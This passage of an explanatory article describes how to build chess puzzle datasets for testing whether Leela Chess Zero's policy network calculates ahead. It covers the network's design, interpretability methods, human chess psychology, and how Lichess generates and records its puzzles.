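# Designing chess puzzle datasets to isolate positions that require calculation

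## What a chess network computes, and the terms needed to study it

A chess puzzle is a position in which the player to move must find the one clearly best move. Players solve puzzles for training, and researchers use them to study how neural networks choose moves. Some chess networks pick strong moves directly from the position, without a separate program that tries out continuations, and nobody designed the steps by which they do it. Such a network may have learned many rules of thumb for recognizing good moves. It may also have learned to represent later moves internally and use them to choose the present one, which researchers call look-ahead. Puzzles can help tell these possibilities apart, but many are too easy because a network can solve them from surface cues alone.

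Much of this work concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the puzzle set that later studies have reused or adapted.

### The engine and the network inside it

The name Leela refers to both a complete chess engine and the neural network at its core. The network has two outputs, or heads. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head predicts whether the player to move will win, draw or lose. The engine uses the network to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the search uses both heads. The policy head provides a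 first guess about which moves to explore, and the value head evaluates each position the search reaches. Moves with a higher policy probability or better predicted results receive more visits, and the engine then plays the most visited move.

The policy network on its own does not search. It runs once on a single position and returns its move probabilities. In the full engine, any comparison of continuations happens in ordinary program code that anyone can inspect, so researchers who want to know what the network has learned must switch the search off. An intermediate mode searches one move ahead outside the network. The program makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on each resulting position and picks the move with the best value, which requires one run per legal move. The release notes for Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* list "policyhead" and "valuehead" as modes of play alongside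 the classic search.

For each position in Leela's self-play games, the policy head learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move, while the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier network's search records, so it had to reproduce in one pass what the search had found by examining many positions. In a later self-play run, which *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used as training data, the search examined 600 positions per move. Such training makes it reasonable to suspect that the network looks ahead internally, but doesn't establish that it does, since good enough pattern recognition could also reproduce much of what a search concludes.

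### From a position to a move in one pass

The network, T82-768x15x24h, is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Leela treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and keeps 768 numbers per square.

The input consists of 12 on-off maps, one for each type of piece on each side, plus extra information such as castling rights. The program always presents the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn chess separately for White and Black. Each square also gets a fixed code that marks which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

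Each layer then moves information between squares through attention. Each of its 24 attention heads computes a 64 × 64 table of weights, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from another. Information can flow between any two squares in either direction, unlike in a language model, where a token receives information only from earlier ones. A module specific to Leela, called smolgen, adjusts the attention weights using the state of the whole board. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each square separately. Across all layers, the 360 heads compute about 1.5 million attention weights in one pass.

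At the end, the policy head turns the numbers on each square into two vectors, one for the square as a starting point and one for the square as a destination. The score of a move, its logit, is the dot product of the first vector at the square the piece leaves and the second vector at the square where it lands. The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

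p(move) = exp(z of that move) / sum of exp(z) over all legal moves

A move's score depends on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands, though pawn promotions need some additional machinery. This is useful for interpretability because whatever the network has computed in favour of a move must be stored on one or both of those squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar holds for future moves earlier in the network, so they looked for information about those moves on the squares they would involve.

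They also fine-tuned the network to work from the current position alone, and found that it kept its strength. The original network takes the last eight positions of the game as input, so a researcher who edited a position would have to invent a matching history.

Leela's policy network plays well without search, though estimates of its strength differ. Jenner and colleagues point to a bot on the chess site Lichess that played using only a policy network, a slightly smaller Leela model, and reached ratings above 2600, below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues ran T82 on Lichess and recorded ratings of 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. Their bot drew its first five moves at random from the network's probabilities to vary the openings, which may explain part of the gap.

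### Where Leela stands in 2026

T82 was the strongest network the Leela project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work, but it is no longer the newest. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* lists two versions of BT4 first, then BT3, then T82, and names a BT4 network as the one the project sends to engine competitions. BT4 has the same 15 layers as T82 but 191 million parameters, with 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads per layer. Using only its policy head, BT4 reached an Elo rating of 2374 in a tournament run by Monroe and colleagues and solved 93.5% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Using its value head, with one run per legal move, it reached 2466 and solved 97.2%. Monroe and colleagues note that scores on this puzzle set are approaching saturation. An unfiltered collection of puzzles is now too easy to separate the strongest networks, let alone to isolate positions that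 require look-ahead.

In the full engine, the new design added more than 100 Elo over an older convolutional network. Even so, Leela has slipped slightly relative to other engines. It was runner-up to Stockfish in six consecutive seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship, up to 2025, according to the tables in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the 2026 season it came third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newcomer, Reckless, with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Leela's networks are still useful to rivals, and the Stockfish project used a strong one to rescore the training positions for Stockfish 19. Progress on new networks has been slow. Jung (2026), in *Lc0 Status Update*, reposted an April report in which the Leela team wrote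 that attempts to train BT4 further by self-play had only returned it to its previous strength.

Interpretability researchers have started to study the project's newer network, BT4. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) analyses BT4's policy network. The look-ahead experiments of Jenner and colleagues, and those of Sandmann and colleagues, concern T82. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes BT4, notes this difference when it draws on Sandmann and colleagues' work. A finding about one network is a reason to test the other, but it does not establish that the same is true there.

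### One short line of play

Jenner and colleagues' running example covers nearly all the chess vocabulary a reader needs. Each square has a name made up of a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8. In the example, it is White's turn to move, and Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7.

| Move | Side | What happens | Target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | White | The knight goes to g6 and attacks the king | g6 |
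| 2nd | Black | The h7 pawn takes the knight | g6 |
| 3rd | White | The rook goes from d4 to h4, checkmate | h4 |

A move here means one action by one side, which chess players call a ply or half-move. They count a white and a black action together as one move, so they would call this three-move line a mate in two. The source square is the square a piece leaves, and the target square is the one it lands on. The first two moves of the example share a target square because the second captures the piece that just moved.

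The knight's move to g6 is a check, an attack on the king that the opponent must answer at once. It is also a sacrifice, because White deliberately gives up material, here the knight, for a later gain. Black's pawn captures the knight and so leaves the h-file, the column of squares in front of the king. The rook then attacks the king along that file from h4. The king cannot escape, so this check is checkmate and ends the game. Players call a short sequence like this, which wins by direct threats and captures, a tactic.

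The three moves form the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides from the starting position. It is also a forced line, in which each side has only one clearly best move at every step. Black's reply is forced in the strictest sense, because taking the knight is the only legal move. Forced lines matter to an experimenter because if Black had several equally good replies, White's 3rd move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single later move to look for inside the network.

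In material terms, White has lost a knight after the first two moves, and only the rook move justifies the loss. If the network has calculated the line, information about h4 should contribute to its preference for g6.

### Patching, ablation and probing

Three methods test for such information using activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

Activation patching measures how much the output depends on one part of the network's internal state. The experimenter makes a copy of the position with one small change that spoils the solution. In the example, the change is on h6, between the rook's target square and the king. The network runs on both positions, then on the original again. During this last run, the experimenter replaces the activations at one chosen place, such as the 768 numbers on h4 after the tenth layer, with those from the altered position, and the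 remaining layers run as usual. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the output relied on information held at h4. The two inputs are identical on h4, so its activations can differ only because earlier layers moved information there from h6. Patching detects only what differs between the two positions, so the choice of altered position determines which mechanisms an experiment can detect.

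Ablation removes a part instead of replacing it, usually by setting its output to zero. The part can be as small as one attention weight. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the weight in one head that carries information from the target square of the 3rd move (here h4) to the target square of the 1st (g6). The method is simple and needs no altered position. However, zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal operation, and performance can then suffer for reasons unrelated to the function under study. A comparison ablation guards against this. In that experiment, it zeroed the other 4,095 weights of the same head all at once.

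Probing asks whether a piece of information is present in the activations at all. The experimenter trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some fact from them, and checks its accuracy on positions held back from training. To predict where the 3rd move will land, Jenner and colleagues gave every square y a score of the form

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

where h_y stands for the activations on square y, h_1 for those on the target square of the 1st move, and U and V are two matrices that the training adjusts. The highest score is the prediction, which in the example should be h4. A flexible enough probe might work out the answer by itself, so they trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters as a baseline. Even a very accurate probe leaves open whether the network uses the information. Patching and ablation intervene in the computation and can answer that,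 which is why the methods appear together.

The results of patching and ablation are reported as changes in log odds. For a move with probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. Jenner and colleagues report an average reduction of 1.88. Starting from 50%, this lowers the log odds from 0 to −1.88, and the probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to about 58%, and from 99% to about 94%. In each case it divides the odds by about 6.6. Log odds suit this kind of network because a move's log odds change one for one with its logit when the other logits stay fixed. In percentages, the same internal change would look large for a move near 50% and small for one near 99%.

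### Why ordinary positions make a poor test

If an experimenter draws positions at random from games, many will not require look-ahead. When the opponent has just taken a piece and the player can recapture, the right move is clear from the current board. In a quiet position, a player can often choose a good move using general principles, such as moving pieces to active squares. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela uses look-ahead in every position, and they note that human players do not either. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, which extends their work, finds the behaviour "highly context-dependent".

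A null result on random positions would therefore be weak evidence that the network cannot look ahead. The positions may not have required it to, and averaging over thousands of easy positions could hide a strong effect in a few hard ones. Ordinary positions also tend to lack a reference line. Monroe and colleagues mention that some of their test positions have several best moves. In those positions, a researcher cannot say which future move the network should represent.

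Puzzles supply the known line, and Jenner and colleagues kept only those that a much weaker network fails to solve. Their results therefore cover unusually complex positions and don't show how much look-ahead contributes to Leela's play over a whole game.

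## State what would count as calculation in a single position

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles because they expected look-ahead to matter most in positions with forcing lines. That expectation comes from how people play chess, and a network may use look-ahead in different positions. An experimenter therefore has to turn the chess player's idea of calculation into a claim about the network that can be tested on a single position.

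### What players mean by calculation

Players distinguish between seeing a move and calculating it. Grandmaster Matthias Wahls explains that a strong player often recognizes a tactical motif in a fraction of a second, after seeing the pattern thousands of times. The player then calculates to check whether the idea works, following a specific sequence of moves and replies until the position is clear enough to judge. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the motif is a rook attacking a cornered king along an open file. The calculation consists of the knight move, the pawn's capture, the rook's move to h4 and the judgement that the king has no escape.

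The best-known procedure comes from the Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov. His *Think Like a Grandmaster* brought the term "candidate moves" into chess literature, according to Aagaard's *Grandmaster Preparation* (2012). Rafael Leitao's *The Candidate Moves Technique* recounts Kotov's view that amateurs go back and forth over the same variations, usually without reaching a conclusion. Kotov's remedy was to list the promising moves first, calculate each one as far as necessary, compare the final positions and only then decide. ChessBio's *Candidate Move* gives the list's usual length as two to five moves.

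Teachers commonly add that players should look at checks, captures and threats first. These forcing moves leave the opponent few sensible replies. A player in check, for example, can only move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker. With so few replies to consider, the player who is calculating can follow a line further before losing track.

According to Lichess' *Candidate Moves*, later writers found Kotov's scheme too rigid, especially its rule that a player should examine each branch only once, which the grandmaster John Nunn criticized. *Chess Recipes from the Grandmaster's Kitchen* gives an example in which White wants to play the queen to b7, then notices that Black has a strong answer, queen to a4. The winning move is the pawn move h3, which prevents Black's counterplay. According to the book, a player is unlikely to list h3 as a candidate before seeing the queen move fail.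 Calculation therefore changes the list of candidates, which Kotov's scheme would have the player complete before calculating. A policy network would have to make any such revision within a single pass through its layers.

Players also notice a difference in effort. One chess player, commenting on a post about the study by Jenner and colleagues, wrote that in a blitz game they would play the knight sacrifice on g6 instantly, checking the conditions of the pattern without needing to look ahead. The commenter said that calculating meant changing the position step by step in the mind, which took willpower. So an experienced human may rely mostly on recognition to solve the same position that illustrates look-ahead in Leela.

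### Recognition and search in human players

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether strong players recognize more or search further. In the founding study, described in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), Adriaan de Groot had players choose a move as though in their own tournament game while saying all their plans and calculations aloud. The participants included grandmasters and two world champions. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how deeply they searched. The masters mostly considered good moves, while the weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones.

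In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for the source of this advantage in perception. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary memory but had stored many familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that this rapid perception produces good moves. Three players is a very small sample, but the results agreed closely with de Groot's.

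Chase and Simon also tested nine tactical positions from a puzzle book. The master recalled 81% of the pieces, the club player 49% and the beginner 33%, and all three did better than on the earlier positions. Some of the earlier positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, which may explain the difference. Chase and Simon identified 18 strong attacks in the middle-game and puzzle positions, and in 11 of them the master recalled at least two of the attacking pieces as part of one chunk. Attacks on the king are standard in puzzles, and a player can evidently store them as patterns.

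The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that this theory neglected search. Holding and Reynolds (1982) briefly showed semi-random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker players did, but they were better at finding the best move. This suggests that they relied on search, since the positions offered few familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that recognition works at every step of look-ahead, because patterns in each imagined position suggest the next move. An unfamiliar position may lead to a familiar one two moves later, so a memory test on the first position cannot rule out recognition.

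Direct measurements of search depth give mixed results. Charness (1981) found that average depth rose by about half a move for every 200 rating points. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* reports that Gobet tested 48 Swiss players and found that the stronger players had a greater average search depth, but did not have a greater maximum depth or examine more positions in total. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

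Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of positions. Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions and found large skill differences in both search depth and the number of positions examined, with some values about ten times those in earlier studies. They concluded that experts rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when the position requires it and time allows.

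Studies of thinking time suggest the same. Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared the first move that players proposed with their choice after up to five minutes. In complex positions, both stronger and weaker players tended to improve on their first idea, and eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) presented the study as evidence favoring deliberation over intuition. In a newer experiment, Raab and co-authors asked players for an intuitive choice, further candidates and a final choice, and found that player level and task type both mattered.

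The most detailed evidence that practice deepens planning comes from a simpler game than chess. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4 × 9 board. They fitted a search model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the model's principal variation. Thirty people played five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points on average. According to the model, 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer lapses of attention, while slightly worse judgement of positions lowered ratings by about 7. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

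These depths are estimated from a model rather than observed directly. In a separate experiment, longer time limits increased the estimated depth but did not improve play. Van Opheusden and colleagues also found that experts remembered the board features that matter in the game better. They suggest that better recognition lets a player evaluate more positions per second and so plan deeper, which is close to Gobet and Simon's view. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) still treat the balance between recognition and look-ahead as debatable.

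Both camps agree that stronger players choose better moves, and this is the most useful point for work on networks. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a correct solution, or from its length, how the player found it. Saariluoma (1990), whom Gobet and Simon cite, found that players tend to choose a longer, stereotyped solution even when a shorter but uncommon one is available. A player who has memorized enough patterns could in principle solve any given puzzle at sight. A position therefore requires calculation only relative to a set of simpler cues, which the experimenter has to specify.

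### Three claims about a network

Kotov's procedure combines several abilities that a network could have separately. A network could represent the later moves of a line without using them, or use one line to choose its move without comparing that line with others.

| Claim | What to observe if it is true | What a network using only present-board cues would show |
|---|---|---|
| It represents future moves of one line | A probe predicts the 3rd move from the activations much better than the same probe does on a random network | Good predictions only where features of the present board give the 3rd move away |
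| It uses them to choose the 1st move | Patching the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the 1st move far more than patching unrelated squares | Large effects on the altered square and the squares of the 1st move, but no special role for the 3rd move's square |
| It compares several lines | Information about the later moves of two lines affects the scores of their respective first moves | Scores for both first moves that do not depend on later moves in either line |

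The first two claims together make up look-ahead. Search requires the third as well.

Evidence for the first claim is easy to overrate. The policy head has to score every legal move, and the 3rd move of a puzzle is sometimes already legal at the start, so a probe might detect the network's score for playing that move immediately. Trained networks may also represent present threats, such as a rook's attack on squares near the king, which can help a probe predict where a later move will land. The random-network baseline does not rule this out, because a random network has not learned to represent threats.

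Testing the second claim requires an intervention. In the running example, if patching h4 changed the odds no more than patching an unrelated square, that would be evidence against the claim. It would not rule out look-ahead, because the network could store information about the rook's move elsewhere. A larger effect at h4 could also come from a learned multi-move pattern that depends on whether h4 is available to the rook, so further tests would be needed to distinguish such a pattern from look-ahead.

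Judging the end of the line is a distinct part of human calculation, and an experimenter can test it on its own. Jenner and colleagues tested it by blocking information that flows out of the third move's target square through attention heads that follow how the moving piece moves. They left the connection to the piece's source square intact. If the third move was a rook move to h4, the network could still represent that move, but it should have had more trouble working out what the rook would do there.

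The third claim is the hardest to test. Jenner and colleagues use the word "look-ahead" because their experiments follow only one line. Jenner strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but had only anecdotal evidence. A network could also look ahead without comparing two calculated lines, by examining one promising line and, if it fails, falling back on a move that looks safe.

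Move probabilities can mislead here because they must add up to 1. Suppose that an intervention damages the network's information about line A and lowers the score of its first move, a. The probability of every other move then rises, including that of b, the first move of line B, even if the network has calculated nothing about line B. The ratio between b and some third move c avoids this problem. From the softmax formula,

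p(b) / p(c) = exp(z of b − z of c)

and the score of a does not appear. To show that line B matters, an experimenter should intervene on a later move of line B and check whether b loses ground to c. The same test on line A, with a in place of b, would show whether the network has worked out both. Even then, a drop in b's score shows only that the network uses the line, and the multi-move pattern explanation remains open for each line.

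### What a position must provide

Some of the requirements these tests set for positions come from what players mean by calculation, and others come only from how researchers measure it.

| Requirement | Origin | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A known future line | Mainly measurement | The experimenter does not know which later move to look for |
| One correct move | Both | A change in preference may only be a switch between good moves |
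| Simple cues that fail | Chess practice | The network can find the move without looking ahead |
| Future squares that can be told apart | Measurement | One square holds information about several moves |
| A network able to solve the position | Measurement | The network may be following a different line |

A probe can reliably predict a known line only if the line is forced. If two continuations were equally good and the dataset recorded one at random, the probe could not exceed 50% accuracy, even if the network had worked out both perfectly. A human player would still call working out both continuations calculation, and perhaps a better example of it, since it involves more than one branch.

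Each puzzle needs a single winning move so that a large drop in that move's log odds means the network has become worse at solving the puzzle. Suppose instead that two moves win, and the network gives each a probability of 45%. An intervention then shifts the network towards the second move, so that the first falls to 25% and the second rises to 65%. The log odds of the first move drop from −0.20 to −1.10, which looks like substantial damage, but the network still gives 90% of its probability to winning moves.

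Requiring simple cues to fail comes closest to what players mean by calculation, and it also affects how clear the results are. Jenner and colleagues first used ordinary tactics puzzles and got noisy results, often with small effects. Jenner thinks many of these puzzles were too easy to solve by pattern matching. The results became cleaner once the team removed puzzles that a much weaker network could solve.

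In simpler tasks, researchers can specify the difficulty exactly. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* sorts its problems by the minimum planning depth they require, from one to eight. In each group, the model that planned to exactly that depth best matched people's first plans. Chess has no equivalent scale for a trained network, because a learned pattern can replace any number of calculated steps. A practical substitute is to check whether a weak network fails on the position. Failure shows that the cues available to that network were not enough, but a larger network might still recognize the solution without calculating.

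Separate squares matter because patching a square replaces everything the network has stored there. In the running example, an effect at g6 could concern either of the first two moves, while an effect at h4 could concern only the rook's move. If the rook also captured on g6, patching that square would disturb the first three moves at once. The small change in the altered position should also be somewhere other than the future square under study, since otherwise patching that square would bring in the change itself. These requirements make no difference to a player, who may need to calculate as much for three captures on one square as for three moves to different squares.

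The network must also solve the puzzle, because if it fails, the recorded line doesn't show what it was considering. Jenner and colleagues point out that Leela might look ahead along some other line in such positions, but that this would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. The requirement therefore excludes calculation that leads to a wrong answer, which is common in people.

White's pawn move to h3 shows how far the two kinds of requirement can differ. A player finds h3 only by calculating that the queen move fails, so finding it counts as calculation by any ordinary standard. But h3 makes no immediate threat that dictates Black's reply, and its main purpose is to prevent a line that never appears on the board, in which the queen moves to a4 in reply to b7. A probe trained on the moves that follow h3 would miss that queen move.

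## Choose where the positions come from

A quiet move like h3 can appear in a dataset only if the method for gathering positions allows it. Every source of chess positions has already selected them in some way, and that selection carries over into the dataset. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles published by Lichess. The Lichess database is a natural choice because it is very large, anyone may use it, and each puzzle comes with a known line of play.

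### How Lichess makes its puzzles

Lichess introduced its present puzzle set in 2020. According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the set started with 650,000 puzzles, and the engine Stockfish examined 40 million nodes per position. A node is a position reached in the engine's search. Lichess estimated that this was equivalent to more than 80 million nodes with Stockfish's older, classical evaluation, or 16 times the limit for the previous set. Lichess has since gone through 600 million games, using more than 100 years of processor time, and its export of 29 July 2026 contains 6,057,356 puzzles.

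All the games are rated games between users of the site. According to a reply to a forum question from SimpleChess1337, the puzzle generator reads the site's database exports, which leave out casual games. The original plan, which Ecosyste.ms' *lichess puzzler* reproduces, had two programs. A generator would propose candidates using Stockfish, and people would review and categorize each one in a validator. In the published database, code assigns the categories and players' votes refine them.

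The forum post *proposing to expand puzzles possible types of scenario* reconstructs how the generator finds positions. An analysis of the game marks large drops in evaluation as blunders, and each blunder gives the other side an opportunity that may make a puzzle. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists 43,030 puzzles under "equality", in which the player rescues a draw from a lost position, but the site shows them only on request, and the poster had never seen one. A researcher who wants the player to be winning in every position should remove the "equality" puzzles.

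The next step is to check that only one move works. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, describe the procedure. If the engine's main line leads to checkmate, no other move by the player may also force mate. In all other positions, the program converts the engine's score c, in hundredths of a pawn, into winning chances between −1 and 1:

w = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 c)) − 1

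The best move must beat the second-best by 0.7 in w at Lichess and by 0.5 in Feng and colleagues' version. The program then plays the best move and the opponent's best reply, and repeats the test on the player's next turn.

If the second-best move leaves the game level (w = 0), the best move must be worth about 4.7 pawns to pass the Lichess test, or 3 pawns to pass the looser one. If the best move is worth nine pawns and the second-best three, the difference in w is only 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43, and the position fails both tests because the player is winning either way. Rejecting such positions suits patching experiments, which need a single winning move.

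The test applies only to the player's turns. On the opponent's turns, the program takes the engine's first choice, even if another reply is nearly as good. A Lichess solution is therefore not always a forced line, so Jenner and colleagues had to add their own condition on the opponent's reply. Lichess also makes an exception for mates in one, where several moves may give checkmate.

Feng and colleagues found that 95.25% of a million Lichess puzzles had a unique solution, compared with 4.32% of positions from ordinary games. Some of the failures may reflect differences between their check and Lichess's own. Rerunning a uniqueness check on the chosen puzzles is still a sensible precaution, especially for a small dataset.

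### Reading a record correctly

One of the sample records that Lichess publishes, puzzle 00sHx, shows what a researcher receives.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Black to move, king on e8 | The board one move before the puzzle starts |
| Moves | e8d7 a2e6 d7d8 f7f8 | The opponent's last move, then the solution |
| Rating | 1760 | Difficulty for human solvers |
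| Rating deviation | 80 | Uncertainty of that rating |
| Popularity | 83 | Weighted votes, from −100 to 100 |
| Plays | 72 | Number of attempts |
| Themes | mate, mateIn2, middlegame, short | Labels for the tactic, game phase and length |

Each record also has a link to the original game and, if the puzzle starts before move 20, the name of the opening. In the sample, the puzzle begins after Black's king moves to d7. White's bishop gives check on e6, the king retreats to d8, and the queen gives checkmate on f8.

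The stored position comes before the opponent's last move, which is easy to overlook. In *Am I missing something in the puzzles database*, the writer took the first listed move of another puzzle for its solution, saw that it lost the game at once, and concluded that the database didn't include solutions. A researcher who made the same mistake would be testing whether a network finds the opponent's blunder. A strong network would appear to fail nearly every puzzle, and keeping only the "solved" ones would leave a collection of tempting mistakes. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) also warns about the stored position, and lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, keeps the opponent's initial move in a separate field.

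Even with the right board, a script can take the wrong move from the list. The third entry is the opponent's reply, and the 3rd move of the line is the fourth entry. A probe trained on the third entry would be predicting the reply, which is often much easier. In 47% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues started from, the reply lands on the same square as the 1st move, so a probe could score 47% by repeating that square. Leela also turns the board in its input when Black is to move, so a script has to convert the squares in the record to match.

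Lichess also measures length by the player's moves alone, as in "mate in 2", while the interpretability papers count moves by both sides. The counts below are from the site's *Puzzle Themes* page on 22 September 2026 and total 6,350,668, somewhat more than the July export.

| Lichess label | Player's moves | Moves in the papers' count | Entries in the record | Puzzles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
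| One-move | 1 | 1 | 2 | 959,551 | 15% |
| Short | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3,250,095 | 51% |
| Long | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1,628,768 | 26% |
| Very long | 4 or more | 7 or more | 8 or more | 512,254 | 8% |

One-move puzzles contain no later move to look for. The other three groups hold about 5.4 million puzzles, six times as many as Jenner and colleagues started with. About 2.1 million of these have at least five moves, which is plenty for testing whether a network looks beyond the third move.

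### Ratings and themes

Lichess treats every attempt at a puzzle as a rated game between the solver and the puzzle, using Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system. When the solver succeeds, the solver's rating rises and the puzzle's falls, and the reverse happens when the solver fails. Lichess gives fewer points when the solver has chosen a theme in advance, because knowing that the solution involves a fork, for example, is a strong hint.

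Ratings of new puzzles are volatile. Puzzle 00008 was rated 1830 after 228 attempts, and 1942 after 7,530 attempts in a later copy of the database on Hugging Face. That copy has ratings from 399 to about 3,370 and includes puzzles nobody has tried. A study that selects by rating should therefore set a minimum number of attempts or a maximum rating deviation. Lichess updates the database every month, so the study should also keep its own copy of the data, as *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* does.

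Even a stable rating measures difficulty only for the site's users. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports an average game rating of 1525 on Lichess, with 10% of players above 2000. Jenner and colleagues considered selecting puzzles by rating but preferred to use a weak network, partly to avoid "human idiosyncrasies". A long but familiar mating sequence may be easy for people and hard for a small network, or the other way round.

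Hand-written code assigns each theme by checking whether the position and the solution meet a condition. For a fork, the piece that has just moved must attack two opposing pieces at once. The division into opening, middlegame and endgame also comes from code, which the forum thread *How are these "themes" given to puzzles?* traces to a file called Divider.scala. Players can then vote on themes, except for those that the code can determine by itself.

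A programmer in *On Making a Puzzle Creation Algorithm* (2023) objected that hand-tuned rules of this kind "can easily go out of hand", as they once did in the evaluation functions of chess engines. Feng and colleagues had similar trouble with their theme detectors, one of which labelled a rook's retreat as an attacking withdrawal when the rook was only preventing checkmate. Themes help find candidates quickly, but someone should check a sample before an experiment relies on them.

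The theme counts also show the likely makeup of a random sample from the database. Checkmates make up 31% of the puzzles, forks 13% and sacrifices 7%. Only 4% are labelled "quiet move", meaning a move that does not check, capture or immediately threaten to capture. About 13% of the puzzles come from games involving a titled player, so most of the blunders behind the puzzles occurred in amateur games.

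### Composed problems and engine tests

Composed problems are the oldest source. Feng and colleagues trace chess puzzles back to the ninth century, before the modern rules. A composer invents a position to display an idea, and often makes the first move look pointless or bad. Composed problems are therefore appealing as a test of whether a network can do without familiar patterns, although they can contain such patterns too.

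Many composed problems ask for checkmate within a fixed number of moves, which makes it difficult to decide what counts as correct. Another first move may also win, only more slowly, and a policy network's input doesn't indicate that the shortest mate is required. Feng and colleagues excluded shortest-mate problems for their own purposes. They also analysed puzzles from chess books with Stockfish and found that some did not have a unique solution. A researcher would have to check every composed problem in the same way as any other position, and some classics would fail.

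Eight experts in the same study rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. The book puzzles scored 2.39 for creativity and 2.05 for counter-intuitiveness, while the Lichess puzzles scored 1.70 for both. The Lichess puzzles were the most counter-intuitive in a sample of a million that fitted the chosen themes, so typical ones would probably have scored lower. Forty puzzles is a small sample, but the results suggest that composers find ideas that automatic selection from games tends to miss.

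Engine developers also collect positions that strong engines misjudge. Feng and colleagues cite several studies of such positions, including one on fortresses, where the weaker side sets up a defence the stronger side cannot break. People have built specialized programs to solve these positions. They have two drawbacks for look-ahead experiments. The engine that would normally confirm the solution may itself be wrong, and a policy network that runs once per position will probably fail most of them, which makes the recorded line much less useful.

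### Positions mined by a written rule

A researcher can also write a new rule and apply it to a large collection of games. The PyPI package *chess-puzzler* repackages the Lichess generator and tagger so that anyone can run them on their own games. With different thresholds, it can collect positions that Lichess rejects.

Lichess users have already tried quite different rules for choosing positions. *Open sourced positional puzzles* presents 2,200 positions, collected with three strong players, in which the best move is positional rather than tactical. *A new kind of puzzles* uses Maia, a family of networks trained to imitate human players at different levels. It keeps a position if some version of Maia blunders in it, and accepts any move that isn't terrible as a solution. This almost reverses the usual puzzle, since many moves are right and a few natural ones are wrong. Such positions could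 test whether a network detects an upcoming refutation, but they provide no single correct move whose log odds an experimenter could follow.

Mining is also the most direct way to study how players compare several lines. A Lichess puzzle record contains one line and no information about the moves the player should reject. Lichess also publishes Stockfish evaluations of 394,669,566 positions, many with two or more lines. A rule could select positions where two plausible first moves are followed by moves that use different squares, giving the experimenter a known line for each first move.

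A rule for mining positions from these evaluations should fix the search depth and the number of lines the engine reports, because the preferred line can change with both. One sample position has three stored analyses. In the deepest, White's best move is bishop to e4, at 3.11 pawns. In the shallowest, a pawn move to h6 comes first at 1.90, just ahead of the bishop move at 1.86.

### Generated puzzles and the search gap

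Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to invent positions. They first trained the networks on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward them only for positions that were legal, had a unique solution by the 0.5 margin, and were counter-intuitive.

They measured counter-intuitiveness by comparing shallow and deep search. A shallow search stands in for a first impression, and a deep search for the truth. If V_t is the engine's evaluation after an amount of search t, and V_T is its evaluation at the end, there are several ways to express the difference:

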